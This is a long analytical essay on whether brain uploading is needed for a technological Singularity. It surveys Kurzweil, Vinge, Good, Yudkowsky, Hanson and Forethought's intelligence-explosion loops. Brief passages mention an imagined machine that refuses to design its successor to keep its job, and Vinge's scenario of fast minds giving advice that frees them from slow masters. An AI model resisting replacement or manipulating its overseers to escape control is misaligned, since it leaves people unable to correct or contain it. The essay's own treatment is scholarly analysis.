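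Leaving the brain in place may not guarantee that the person survives. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you." If she is right, people could unknowingly end their own lives by enhancing themselves, even if nothing is copied. Her warning applies to radical enhancement, so a modest implant might be safe even if a millionfold expansion were not.

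### What Kurzweil says about uploading

The magazine article from 2000 is about uploading in the strict sense. In its opening scene, Nellie uses an implant to meet her friend Winston in a virtual café in Paris. Winston's body died in an accident a few weeks earlier, but technicians reached him in time for a full upload.

Kurzweil then describes two ways to scan a brain. One is destructive: the brain is frozen and scanned in thin slices. A condemned killer had already let researchers scan his body and brain this way, producing 10 billion bytes of data, but the resolution was too low to show the connections between neurons. In the other method, billions of nanobots would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record every relevant detail. Kurzweil expected this to be possible within thirty years, or by about 2030.

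Kurzweil was not sure that being copied would help the person scanned. After the nanobots finished, the old Ray would still be there, watching a new Ray succeed at things he could only dream of. The old Ray might wish the new one well, but would conclude that "he is not me, because I'm still here." Merging avoids this problem because it creates no second Ray, which may be one reason it suits Kurzweil's hopes better than copying, though he does not say so.

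In the same article, Kurzweil wrote that the melding of humans and machines "starts with uploading, or scanning the brain into a computer." This is the closest he comes to making uploading a necessary first step. By 2005 he was describing a different use for brain scans. When the questioner in his dialogue asks whether people will just copy a human brain into a supercomputer, he says he would rather put it that researchers will learn the brain's methods and add them to the techniques they already use to build AI. That requires studying brains in general but doesn't require reproducing any particular person.

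The 2005 dialogue still includes uploading, but as a separate benefit. Kurzweil says that nanobots will ultimately scan "all the salient details of our brains from inside," so that people can make backups and then recreate a brain in a more capable material. The first chapter of his book from that year lists many principles that the Singularity involves, but copying a person is not among them. The closest item is a forecast that machines will eventually download skills and knowledge from humans.

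Kurzweil has kept roughly the same date for scanning. According to COSM, the host George Gilder asked him at a 2019 conference how far people were from collecting everything in a brain. Kurzweil replied that this would require going inside the brain, which would be possible in the 2030s. The jacket of the 2024 book includes the question of who people will become if their minds "can be stored and duplicated."

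Kurzweil therefore treats uploading as another use for the technology that makes merger possible, not as part of his definition of the Singularity. He expects the scanning to be possible before 2045, his date for the Singularity, so uploading could come first.

Other people have linked uploading to 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. Live Science's *The Singularity Is Near*, a report on a 2013 conference in New York, begins with some futurists' prediction that people will achieve digital immortality by that year by uploading their minds. Dmitry Itskov, a Russian multimillionaire, conceived the conference, and Kurzweil spoke at it. A reader who saw Kurzweil's name, his date and the title of his book together could easily conclude that uploading was what he meant by the Singularity.

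### Kurzweil's view in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil has not changed his definition or his main dates. In a 2025 lecture, quoted in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he said that by 2045, "once we have fully merged with AI," human intelligence would expand a millionfold, and that "this is what we call the singularity." In a 2026 podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said he still predicted human-level AI for 2029, although Musk was predicting 2026. Kurzweil's forecast once seemed very early but is now one of the more cautious ones.

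His predicted dates for getting machines into the brain have moved slightly later. In 2000 he wrote that people would swallow or inject billions of nanobots in 2029. In the 2025 lecture he put this in the 2030s. In April 2026 he said, as recorded in Future Nexus' *Overheard At HumanX 2026* (2026), that AI would be "going inside your brain by the early 2030s," and that people would not be able to tell whether an idea was their own or the AI's.

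Kurzweil has also taken a job connected with the merger. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that in September he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to put magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company is still doing preclinical work, including experiments on mice, and the cap it showed was a nonfunctional model.

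Kurzweil has long used "human" broadly enough to include machines. In 2005 he wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological." When Fortune asked him in November 2026 whether people can merge their brains with AI, he said that putting language and purpose into a machine has "already been done," and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are." If building a machine counts as expanding people, a merger would not require an implant. Because he wrote something similar in 2005, the remark is not good evidence that he has changed his mind, but it shows how much his definition depends on what he counts as a merger.

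### Whether a definition can settle the question

Kurzweil's definition makes merging with machines necessary to the Singularity only because he has chosen to use the word that way, and it does not make a merger any more likely. If superintelligent machines ran the world's economy in 2045 and nobody had merged with them, Kurzweil would have to say that the Singularity had not happened, while Vinge would say that it had, even if they agreed about every fact.

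The definition can also mislead people about the evidence. Kurzweil's charts of falling computing costs are evidence about computers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether implants will be safe or whether healthy people will want them. When "Singularity" refers to both the machines and the merger, the success of his forecasts about machines can make the merger seem equally well supported.

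He argues separately that people will accept the implants. In the Science Friday interview, he pointed out that people who say they would never connect their brains to the cloud also didn't expect, twenty years earlier, to carry phones everywhere. This is a fair warning against trusting what people say about products they have never used. But putting down or replacing a phone is much easier than removing nanobots from the brain.

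Kurzweil also doesn't show that merging with machines is necessary to cause the Singularity. In the 2005 book, he says machines will have access to their own source code and will improve themselves in a cycle that "unaided human intelligence will not be able to follow." These machines don't need to be attached to human brains to keep improving.

Still, there is a case for Kurzweil's choice of words. The remark Ulam recalled was about human affairs, and a word for a turning point in history ought to refer to a change in people's lives. If a superintelligent machine proved theorems in a sealed building while everyone outside lived as before, few historians would call that a turning point. Kurzweil could reasonably say that he reserves the word for the moment when human life changes, and that no change would go deeper than a change in how people think.

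This reply supports Kurzweil's broader definition, about irreversible change, better than the one about merger. Human life can change profoundly while brains stay the same. In October 2026, according to Kahn, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers that addressed more than 370 open problems in mathematics. Some mathematicians grieved over lost opportunities for human achievement and wondered whether to keep working. If machines did the same to every profession, or took over governments, human affairs could not continue as before, even if nobody had an implant. To make merger essential, Kurzweil would have to show that none of these changes would be large enough.

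His explanation of the metaphor creates another difficulty. He chose the word "singularity" because people cannot comprehend such a radical shift with their current intelligence, but he adds that they will enhance their minds "quickly enough to adapt" during the transition. His 2005 book says that the changes will appear to rupture history from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity." If everyone merged in time, nobody living through the Singularity would experience it as a rupture. The metaphor best fits people who have not merged, and it would fit them just as well if the machines had advanced without anyone merging with them.

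## The view that greater-than-human intelligence is enough

Forty years before Kurzweil's book, the British mathematician I. J. Good explained how machines could surpass people without merging with them. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, coined the term "intelligence explosion." Vinge quoted him at length in 1993. Both men thought that what matters is the arrival of an intelligence greater than any human's, whatever its origin.

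### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument more precise. It has four steps.

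1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

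All of this depends on someone building the first ultraintelligent machine, which Good thought more likely than not to happen before the year 2000. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine would go further, since it could probably be made ultraintelligent "at double the cost", a figure he presented as a guess.

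No step in the argument involves copying a human mind. The definition covers any machine with the required abilities, whether it is an upload or a program not based on any brain.

Elsewhere in the paper, Good wrote that designers would need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. He also estimated that at ten dollars per artificial neuron, a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of all the neurons in a brain. But he doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes," a joke unit based on an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world. Good mentioned simulating a brain only as something too expensive to try, and he did not suggest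 simulating any particular person's brain.

The weak point in the argument is the word "unquestionably." If people can build a certain machine, and that machine is a better designer than they are, it should be able to build something better than itself. That gives one improvement, but an explosion needs the improvements to continue without shrinking too fast. Good considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job, and he answered that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His answer deals with the machine's motives, but not with the possibility that improvements become harder and harder to find.

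### Vinge's four routes

Vinge thought Good had captured "the essence of the runaway," but he allowed for more ways to start it and listed four in his 1993 paper. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhuman themselves. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

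Vinge's list of four routes to superhuman intelligence does not include uploading. Only the first route requires a machine that is intelligent by itself, and the other three start with living people and leave them alive. Since Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, any of the four would be enough to bring it about.

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for enhancing people and their tools instead of building a separate AI. He thought this was very likely easier, because "In humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved." Adding to a mind that works should be easier than finding out what a mind is and building one. He believed amplification had already begun without anyone noticing, since a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test.

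His suggestions for speeding it up were mostly modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and software to take guidance from its users as well as give it. He thought the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. Connecting computers directly to the brain would be harder. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and tapping the optic nerve might provide a million, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely.

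That last example shows what is missing from Vinge's case. Someone who starts with a working brain is limited by its fixed size and slow cells, and the patient has to survive the operation, whereas the designer of an AI can add more processors. Vinge himself became less hopeful about biology. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) wrote that biological life has its virtues but "doesn't have legs" in this context.

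Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, as Musk and Altman now hope merging will be, but he was disappointed. One reader of his 1993 draft pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite." Vinge worried that enhanced people would keep instincts shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and he thought a creature built from scratch might be kinder.

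Vinge's argument that it is easier to start with a working mind applies to uploading too, since engineers could copy a brain without first understanding it. He never claimed to rule out uploading. In the 2010 talk he listed it with intelligence amplification and virtual reality as one of the "human-centered possibilities" that enthusiasts had concentrated on for twenty years. He called these interesting but "only a part of the broad range of possibilities." By then his own list included Digital Gaia, his name for a route in which networked sensors and processors spread through every object. When people teased him about a "Rapture of the Nerds," he could answer that this version was more like animism than an apocalypse.

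Vinge considered the variety of possible routes to a Singularity one of the strongest reasons to expect one. That reasoning would fail if uploading were a necessary cause, because every route would then depend on uploading, and none could succeed if it proved impossible.

### Copying "pieces of ego"

One passage in the 1993 paper seems to contradict this view. Vinge asks what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged," and when a self can grow or shrink to suit the problem it is working on. He calls these "essential features of strong superhumanity and the Singularity." By strong superhumanity he means a mind that is better than a human one in kind, not just faster. If copying minds is essential to the Singularity, uploading might seem to be part of its definition after all.

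Copying minds is not a cause of the Singularity in Vinge's account. He describes all four routes without it and introduces it only when he discusses what life might be like afterward. He reasons that superhuman minds would probably be able to exchange information much faster than speech or writing allows, and that once two minds share enough of their contents, the boundary between them matters little. In a 1996 essay, which he later attached to his replies to a group of critics, Vinge imagined a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many already superhuman. Large minds would form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones, "perhaps of merely human size," when that was more efficient.

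The word "essential" suggests that copying is part of the Singularity, but Vinge used such words freely. The same paper names two other essences of the Singularity, superhumanity and the "intellectual runaway." When critics pressed him in 1998, he reduced his position to two claims, that people would plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technology kept progressing for some years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. In a message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list that September, Vinge added that the form of the posthuman world "is not at all specified or restricted." He could not have written that if he had considered copyable minds part of the definition.

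Vinge is best read as saying that copyable minds are a likely result of the Singularity. Even if they were a necessary part of it, uploading would not have to be, because the selves in Vinge's network might never have been human. An AI is already a program, so its owners can copy it like any other file. Minds that split and merge could therefore become common without anyone scanning a brain.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

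Vinge's two claims, about greater intelligence and about how hard its consequences are to understand, don't cover everything people mean by the Singularity. Yudkowsky distinguished three theses from "geek religion" and assigned them to three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change holds that new technology speeds up further technological progress, so the next few decades will bring more change than people expect from experience. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when technologies such as AI will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as the school's main advocate. Uploading might be one of the inventions that contribute to this progress, but progress would follow the same curve without it.

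The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge, starts from the fact that human brains have produced all progress so far. It holds that once something smarter exists, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, the future is completely unpredictable. Anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play as well as Deep Blue, and the same applies to predicting what a superhuman mind will do. The argument depends on minds being smarter than people, which uploading would not guarantee. An otherwise unchanged upload running at normal speed would be about as predictable as the person it came from.

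Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school, which holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. In Yudkowsky's example, people with brain-computer interfaces would use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. The school's strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence appears. Uploads who redesigned themselves could create this loop, but so could AI programs or people with implants.

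Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For instance, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that a superhuman mind will be predictable and won't speed up chip design. Many people combine the schools anyway. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, AI alignment researchers now seldom use the word "singularity."

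Uploads could transform the economy without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) discusses a model by Hanson in which companies run scanned human brains as workers. Hanson calculated that the world economy would double within months. But nobody in the model is smarter than the smartest human, so it doesn't cover what happens when smarter minds build still smarter ones.

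### Two illustrations of growth

Simple mathematics can show what an explosion requires. The numbers below are invented, and neither illustration is a forecast.

Illustration 1: each generation takes half as long as the last. Chalmers's chip designers followed the same pattern, but here the first generation of machines takes 10 years to produce the next. The total is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20 years.

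The tenth generation takes about a week, and no generation, however late in the series, finishes after year 20.

Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference. If each generation took 90 percent as long as the last, the total would be 100 years, and if each took just as long, the total would have no limit. It would also have no limit if there were a minimum time per generation. If that minimum were three months, the halving would stop after the sixth generation, in the twentieth year, and after that there would be four generations a year indefinitely. The sum also leaves out how much better each generation is, and endless improvements could add up to very little if they shrank quickly enough.

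Illustration 2: capability improves itself. Let I stand for the capability available for research, and suppose it grows according to

dI/dt = kI^p.

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant k sets the general pace, and p determines how much extra capability speeds up further progress. Let I equal 1 at the start and k equal 0.1 a year. The solutions are

- for p = 0.5, I = (1 + 0.05t)^2
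- for p = 1, I = e^(0.1t)
- for p = 1.5, I = 1/(1 − 0.05t)^2

where t is the number of years.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

With p at 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last. With p at 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about seven years. With p at 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula goes to infinity at year 20. Yet the three curves are nearly the same for the first five years, so people living through that period would find it hard to tell which one they were on.

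Uploading could supply I, since a building full of emulated engineers would add to the capability available for research. AI programs, or ordinary people with better tools, would do the same. The equation requires only some capability that can be used to increase itself.

Vinge's Singularity also does not require the formula to go to infinity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a singularity as "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite." In his 1998 replies, he called even a sudden acceleration only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. The slowest of the three curves could therefore produce a Singularity in his sense if it eventually passed the level of the best human minds.

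### Software, chips and factories

Good wrote in general terms about machines designing machines. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, divides the process into three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, training data and other software used to build their successors. In the chip technology loop, they take over research at companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC and design better chips. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots do all the work of making more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. Having better chips, or more of them, makes AI more capable even if its software stays the same. It also lets the owners run more copies at once, which is like hiring more researchers.

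Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI laboratories can observe their own work. They expect chip research to come next and physical production last. Each feedback loop would probably still be running when the next began, so they consider three kinds of intelligence explosion.

| Type of explosion | What AI automates | Main source of delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
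|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training new models, about three months | About 50% | About 10^12 times |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | Producing new chips, many months | About 75% | About 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and chip production | Building factories, years | About 90% | About 10^23 times |

Effective compute counts improvements in software as if they were extra hardware, so a program that does the same job with half as much computing doubles effective compute. The last column gives estimates of how far effective compute could rise before reaching physical limits, using only energy captured on Earth. All the figures are very rough, and the probabilities leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

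Progress accelerates when doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. Suppose twice as much work makes AI software three times as efficient. The same chips can then do three times as much research, so the next doubling of effort arrives sooner than the last. If twice the work made the software only 1.5 times as efficient, each doubling would take longer. In the second illustration, p is above 1 when the result more than doubles and below 1 when it less than doubles.

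For software, Davidson and colleagues cite a best estimate close to this dividing line, at 1.2 doublings of output for every doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The evidence on chips is more favorable, since doubling all inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. The argument for factories is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design would push the result above a doubling.

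These delays make some older scenarios less plausible. In his 2005 talk, Vinge gave some credence to a "hard takeoff" that might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. Davidson and colleagues think a transition in hours or days is now very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes months. They think it fairly plausible that better software alone will not be enough, and that a full-stack explosion will begin at about the pace of the early 2020s and become extremely fast only later.

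The workers in all three loops are AI systems and robots. Emulated engineers could do the same jobs, but Davidson and colleagues do not need them for any of their estimates.

### Diminishing returns

The main objection to the intelligence explosion is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, compares designing intelligence to simulating molecules, where even the fastest approximate methods need computing power that grows with the square of the problem's size. Suppose that intelligence is like this, and that a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. Naam calculates that the AI could design a successor only 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage an improvement of 19 percent, and the gains would go on shrinking. Each generation multiplies intelligence by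 the square root of the previous factor, so the total gain over the first AI is

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2.

An endless series of redesigns would only double the AI's intelligence.

The arithmetic is right, but the model bases each gain on how much the designer has just improved, which implies that a designer whose intelligence stayed the same could make no progress. Yet human engineers have made computers enormously more powerful without any comparable change in their own brains.

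Naam's other example is more convincing. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This loop has been running for decades, yet the time chips take to double in power has stayed roughly constant. Naam also points out that the first AI to surpass any individual will not surpass all the people and computers that built it. Good's definition does not address this, because it compares the machine with "any man however clever" and not with a company.

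But steady doubling is much better than gains that shrink toward zero. It corresponds to p = 1, not to Naam's square roots. Intel's loop has also never been complete, because its engineers did not get faster along with its processors. Yudkowsky makes this point about all of human history. People invented farming, science and computers, but could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to make its own mind larger or faster. Owners could also answer the comparison between one machine and a large company by running many copies of the machine.

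Yudkowsky also describes a bleaker version of the objection, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle." In many computing problems, each equal gain in performance requires several times as much computing power as the last. If research were like that, a million copies of von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. Vinge took a similar possibility seriously, imagining a law under which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from a thousand units of hardware to a million would then double the software's effectiveness, and the next doubling would require a trillion. In September 1998 he ranked a future in which people never learn to manage complex software, and so never reach a Singularity, as the second most likely outcome.

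Yudkowsky replies by pointing to human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, each major step should have taken evolution far longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified." The timing is evidence that brains did not become sharply harder to improve near the human level, but a change that was easy for natural selection may be hard for an engineer, and vice versa.

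Measurements of AI research are more relevant, but they don't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with a nuclear reactor, where the reaction depends on whether each neutron leads on average to more or less than one other. In the first reactor, in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been just below one, the reaction would have leveled off. The estimate of 1.2 for AI software is above a similar threshold for explosive growth, but its range extends well below one.

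Progress could also stall for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examine two: training an AI from scratch takes months, and researchers need expensive computing power to test new algorithms. They conclude that there may be ways around both. In a summary of the paper, they point out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so these might keep getting faster as the software improved. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more skeptical and argues that the case for a software explosion rests on weak data and badly specified models, and that only targeted experiments are likely to settle the question. That seems right for software alone, where the existing estimates allow either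 answer.

Engineers emulated by copying human brains would face the same design problems as AI systems, and if good ideas ran out for one group, they would run out for the other. Emulation could add more workers, but so could running extra copies of an AI.

Diminishing returns also weaken Good's conclusion more than Vinge's. Suppose AI systems surpassed the best human minds in every field but then improved only slowly, because each further step was much harder. There would be no explosion, and Good would have been wrong about what follows from the first ultraintelligent machine. But people would still share the world with intelligences greater than their own, which is all Vinge's definition requires.

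## The view that uploading is one way to start a Singularity

If brain emulation worked, engineers could copy an upload, edit it and run it faster than a living brain. Copies of one skilled worker could form a large, fast workforce, which could then do the research that an intelligence explosion requires. Uploading would therefore be enough to start the Singularity.

### Porting a mind

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) wrote that nine years of AI research had given him the impression that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face. Computers might match the brain's raw power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. He suggested "porting" the software already in people's heads. A programmer who moves an old program to a new kind of computer needs to know the language it is written in, but not why it works. In a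 brain, the language is the behavior of small parts such as cells and synapses. An engineer who could model each part well enough, and record how the parts of one person's brain connect, could build a model that acts like that person without understanding how the person thinks.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written after a workshop in Oxford, describes what uploading would take. Technicians would have to scan an entire brain finely enough to follow nerve fibers 50 nanometers thick or thinner. The consensus at the workshop was that this required a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers. Most scanning methods cannot handle large volumes, so the technicians would cut the brain into pieces and match up the severed cells on either side of each cut. Software would then trace every cell, identify its type and its synapses, and estimate the numbers needed to simulate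 it. Finally, a very large computer would run the model, along with a simulated body and perhaps an environment.

The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a cutoff below which a system's details make no difference to its behavior. A programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its logic operations and ignoring the electric currents underneath. The brain may have a similar cutoff, perhaps at the synapse. If it doesn't, emulation is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom also admit that engineers would need some theory of how the brain works to know which details to record.

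A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, identifies the critical uncertainty as the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. Drugs, lost sleep and small genetic differences all affect how people learn and feel, so small errors in modeling these rules could produce an upload who is "effectively drunk or insane" and whose copies would be useless as workers.

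Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several levels of success. The first two columns below list the main ones, and the third covers which of them an employer would need.

| Level of emulation | What it achieves | Needed for a workforce? |
|---|---|---|
| Species-generic | The full range of human behavior and learning | Yes |
| Individual | Most of one particular person's memories and skills | Not strictly, but it saves years of training |
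| Social role | The ability to do a normal human job | Yes |
| Mind | Conscious experience like the original person's | No |
| Personal identity | The survival of the original person | No |

The route could therefore work even if Gubrud is right that uploading kills the patient, or if no program can be conscious. Chalmers similarly sets consciousness aside by measuring intelligence only by behavior. He argues that a system that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

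### An economy of uploads

In Hanson's essay, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. The copy would have her memories and skills but none of her possessions, and would need to earn a living. The lawyer accepts if she thinks such a life would be worth living. If lawyers earn enough, investors could lend the copy the price of its hardware and expect repayment. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until pay for contract lawyers falls to the lowest amount that any such upload will accept. By then, a large fraction of contract lawyers could be copies of the same woman.

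Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but a few willing ones would be enough. Their copies would need no childhood or schooling, so the population could grow as fast as factories could build computers for it.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that an economy of uploads, which he calls "ems," would double every few weeks, mainly because workers could be manufactured. At present, a company can buy more machines within months, but new workers take about two decades to grow up. If factories could produce workers too, the whole economy could grow at the speed of manufacturing. Hanson bases his estimate on how long today's factories take to make products equal to their own mass and on how growth has sped up in the past.

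Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, gives his baseline as at least one doubling a month, compared with one about every 15 years now. Monthly doubling would multiply the economy by

2^12 = 4,096

in a single year. At today's rate, the same growth would take 180 years.

Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) gives the historical part of the argument. Foraging, farming and industrial economies each grew at a steady pace, and each sudden change from one to the next made growth more than a hundred times faster. Only two such changes have happened, so the pattern is weak evidence for a third. The argument from factories is better, but it assumes that supplies of energy and raw materials grow fast enough and that governments allow the copying. Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and accepts that strict worldwide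 controls could prevent the whole development.

According to Reason, Hanson thinks that uploading a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, would provide all the variety the economy needs, because billions of copies could descend from each one.

If output grew four-thousandfold in a year, human affairs could hardly go on as before, so this would be a Singularity in the broad sense. But Hanson expects engineers to find only a limited set of useful changes to brains they do not understand, so his scenario lacks the superhuman minds that Vinge considered essential.

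### Speed and copies

Hanson also considers it a myth that running uploads faster than people would do much for economic growth. In his model, the growth comes mostly from making more workers. Speed might be more important in research, where one discovery often has to wait for another. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a year in

8,766 hours / 1,000 = 8.8 hours,

so it could start a year-long project at breakfast and finish it by early evening. Combining speed with copying gives a much larger number. If 1,000 copies of a researcher ran at 100 times human speed for a year, they would do

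1,000 × 100 × 1 = 100,000 researcher-years of work.

This counts time spent working, not discoveries, and there are several reasons why the discoveries might not keep pace.

Some experiments involve waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. Suppose a project needs nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for cells to grow or machines to run. At 100 times human speed, the thinking takes 33 days, but the waiting still takes a year. The whole project goes about nine times faster, and even faster thinking could never make it more than ten times faster. Research on brain emulation would have this problem too. The 2026 memo estimates that each batch of laboratory neurons would need one to three months to mature before experiments could begin, even if a superintelligent AI were in charge. Mathematicians and programmers would have much less waiting to do.

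Fast uploads would also be expensive. Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, so 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed would cost about as much as 100,000 at normal speed. On current hardware, one upload would need about 20,000 top-end AI chips, according to the memo's central estimate. The chips would all have to finish each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time before any could start on the next, which limits the upload to about five times human speed. A thousand copies would occupy 20 million chips, half of the memo's projected world total for the end of 2026, and do 5,000 researcher-years of work a year instead of 100,000. Each hour of an upload's thinking would cost at least $8,000, about 40 times as much as hiring a senior professional. Hanson was writing about cheaper, specialized machines that might exist within a century, so the memo's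 estimates do not refute him, but they make a sudden start to a Singularity with today's technology look unlikely.

Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a blog post defending his book, Hanson responds to people who imagine a million top researchers, each running at a million times human speed, completing three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. He says that where economists have measured it, progress has looked more like the square root of the number of researchers. By that pattern, a field that grew from 1,000 researchers to the equivalent of 101,000 would progress only about ten times as fast. A thousand copies of one person might make less progress than the square root predicts, since they would start with the same habits and blind spots.

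A tenfold increase would still fit a century of progress into a decade, so uploads would be important even though the example overstates what they could do.

### Whether faster means smarter

Vinge had a more basic doubt about speed. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Within a few years, the prisoners could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free, and each of those years would last about half a minute for the masters. Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity." It would be dangerous but still a human sort of mind, and he thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, each of which would feel like about 19,000 years.

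Vinge found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, so he drew an analogy with dogs: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" If not, a human mind running very fast might never reach the insights of a better kind of mind.

The comparison is a little unfair to people, who, unlike dogs, write down what they learn for others to build on. People went from living in farming villages to building computers without much change in their brains. A thousand extra years of human thought would surely produce ideas that nobody has today. But more time would not help people understand ideas that are too complicated for any human brain, if such ideas exist.

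Chalmers reaches a similar limit by another argument. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a working emulation would be a human-level AI. To go beyond that level, engineers need a method they can easily improve, which he calls an "extendible" method. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same drawback, because past a certain point a better emulation is just a more accurate copy of the same brain.

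Advocates of the upload route can reply that the copies could be modified. Vinge added that a dog's mind might achieve something different if it were "cleverly rewired" before anyone sped it up. Engineers could try the same with people by saving an upload, making one change, running the old and new versions from the same starting point and keeping whichever did better. They would not need a theory of intelligence to do this. Hanson mentioned experiments of this kind, including the equivalents of mind-altering drugs and torture. He did not advocate them, but he expected that someone would use them if they worked. The memo expresses doubt about this approach, because small chemical changes already alter people's personalities and making someone much smarter would be a far larger intervention.

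Employers could also choose whom to copy. Hanson expects the typical upload to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. This selection would greatly raise average ability but could not produce anyone better than the best human available.

Uploads could organize themselves in ways that people can't. A team that worked well together could be copied as a team. In Hanson's account, short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. An upload makes them at the start of the working day, and they end or retire when the day is over. An uploaded programmer could spend a subjective lifetime on a single piece of software while a few weeks passed in the outside world. Vinge would have trouble dismissing such a group as merely human, because one of his four routes to the Singularity is a computer network that, together with its users, becomes superhumanly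 intelligent.

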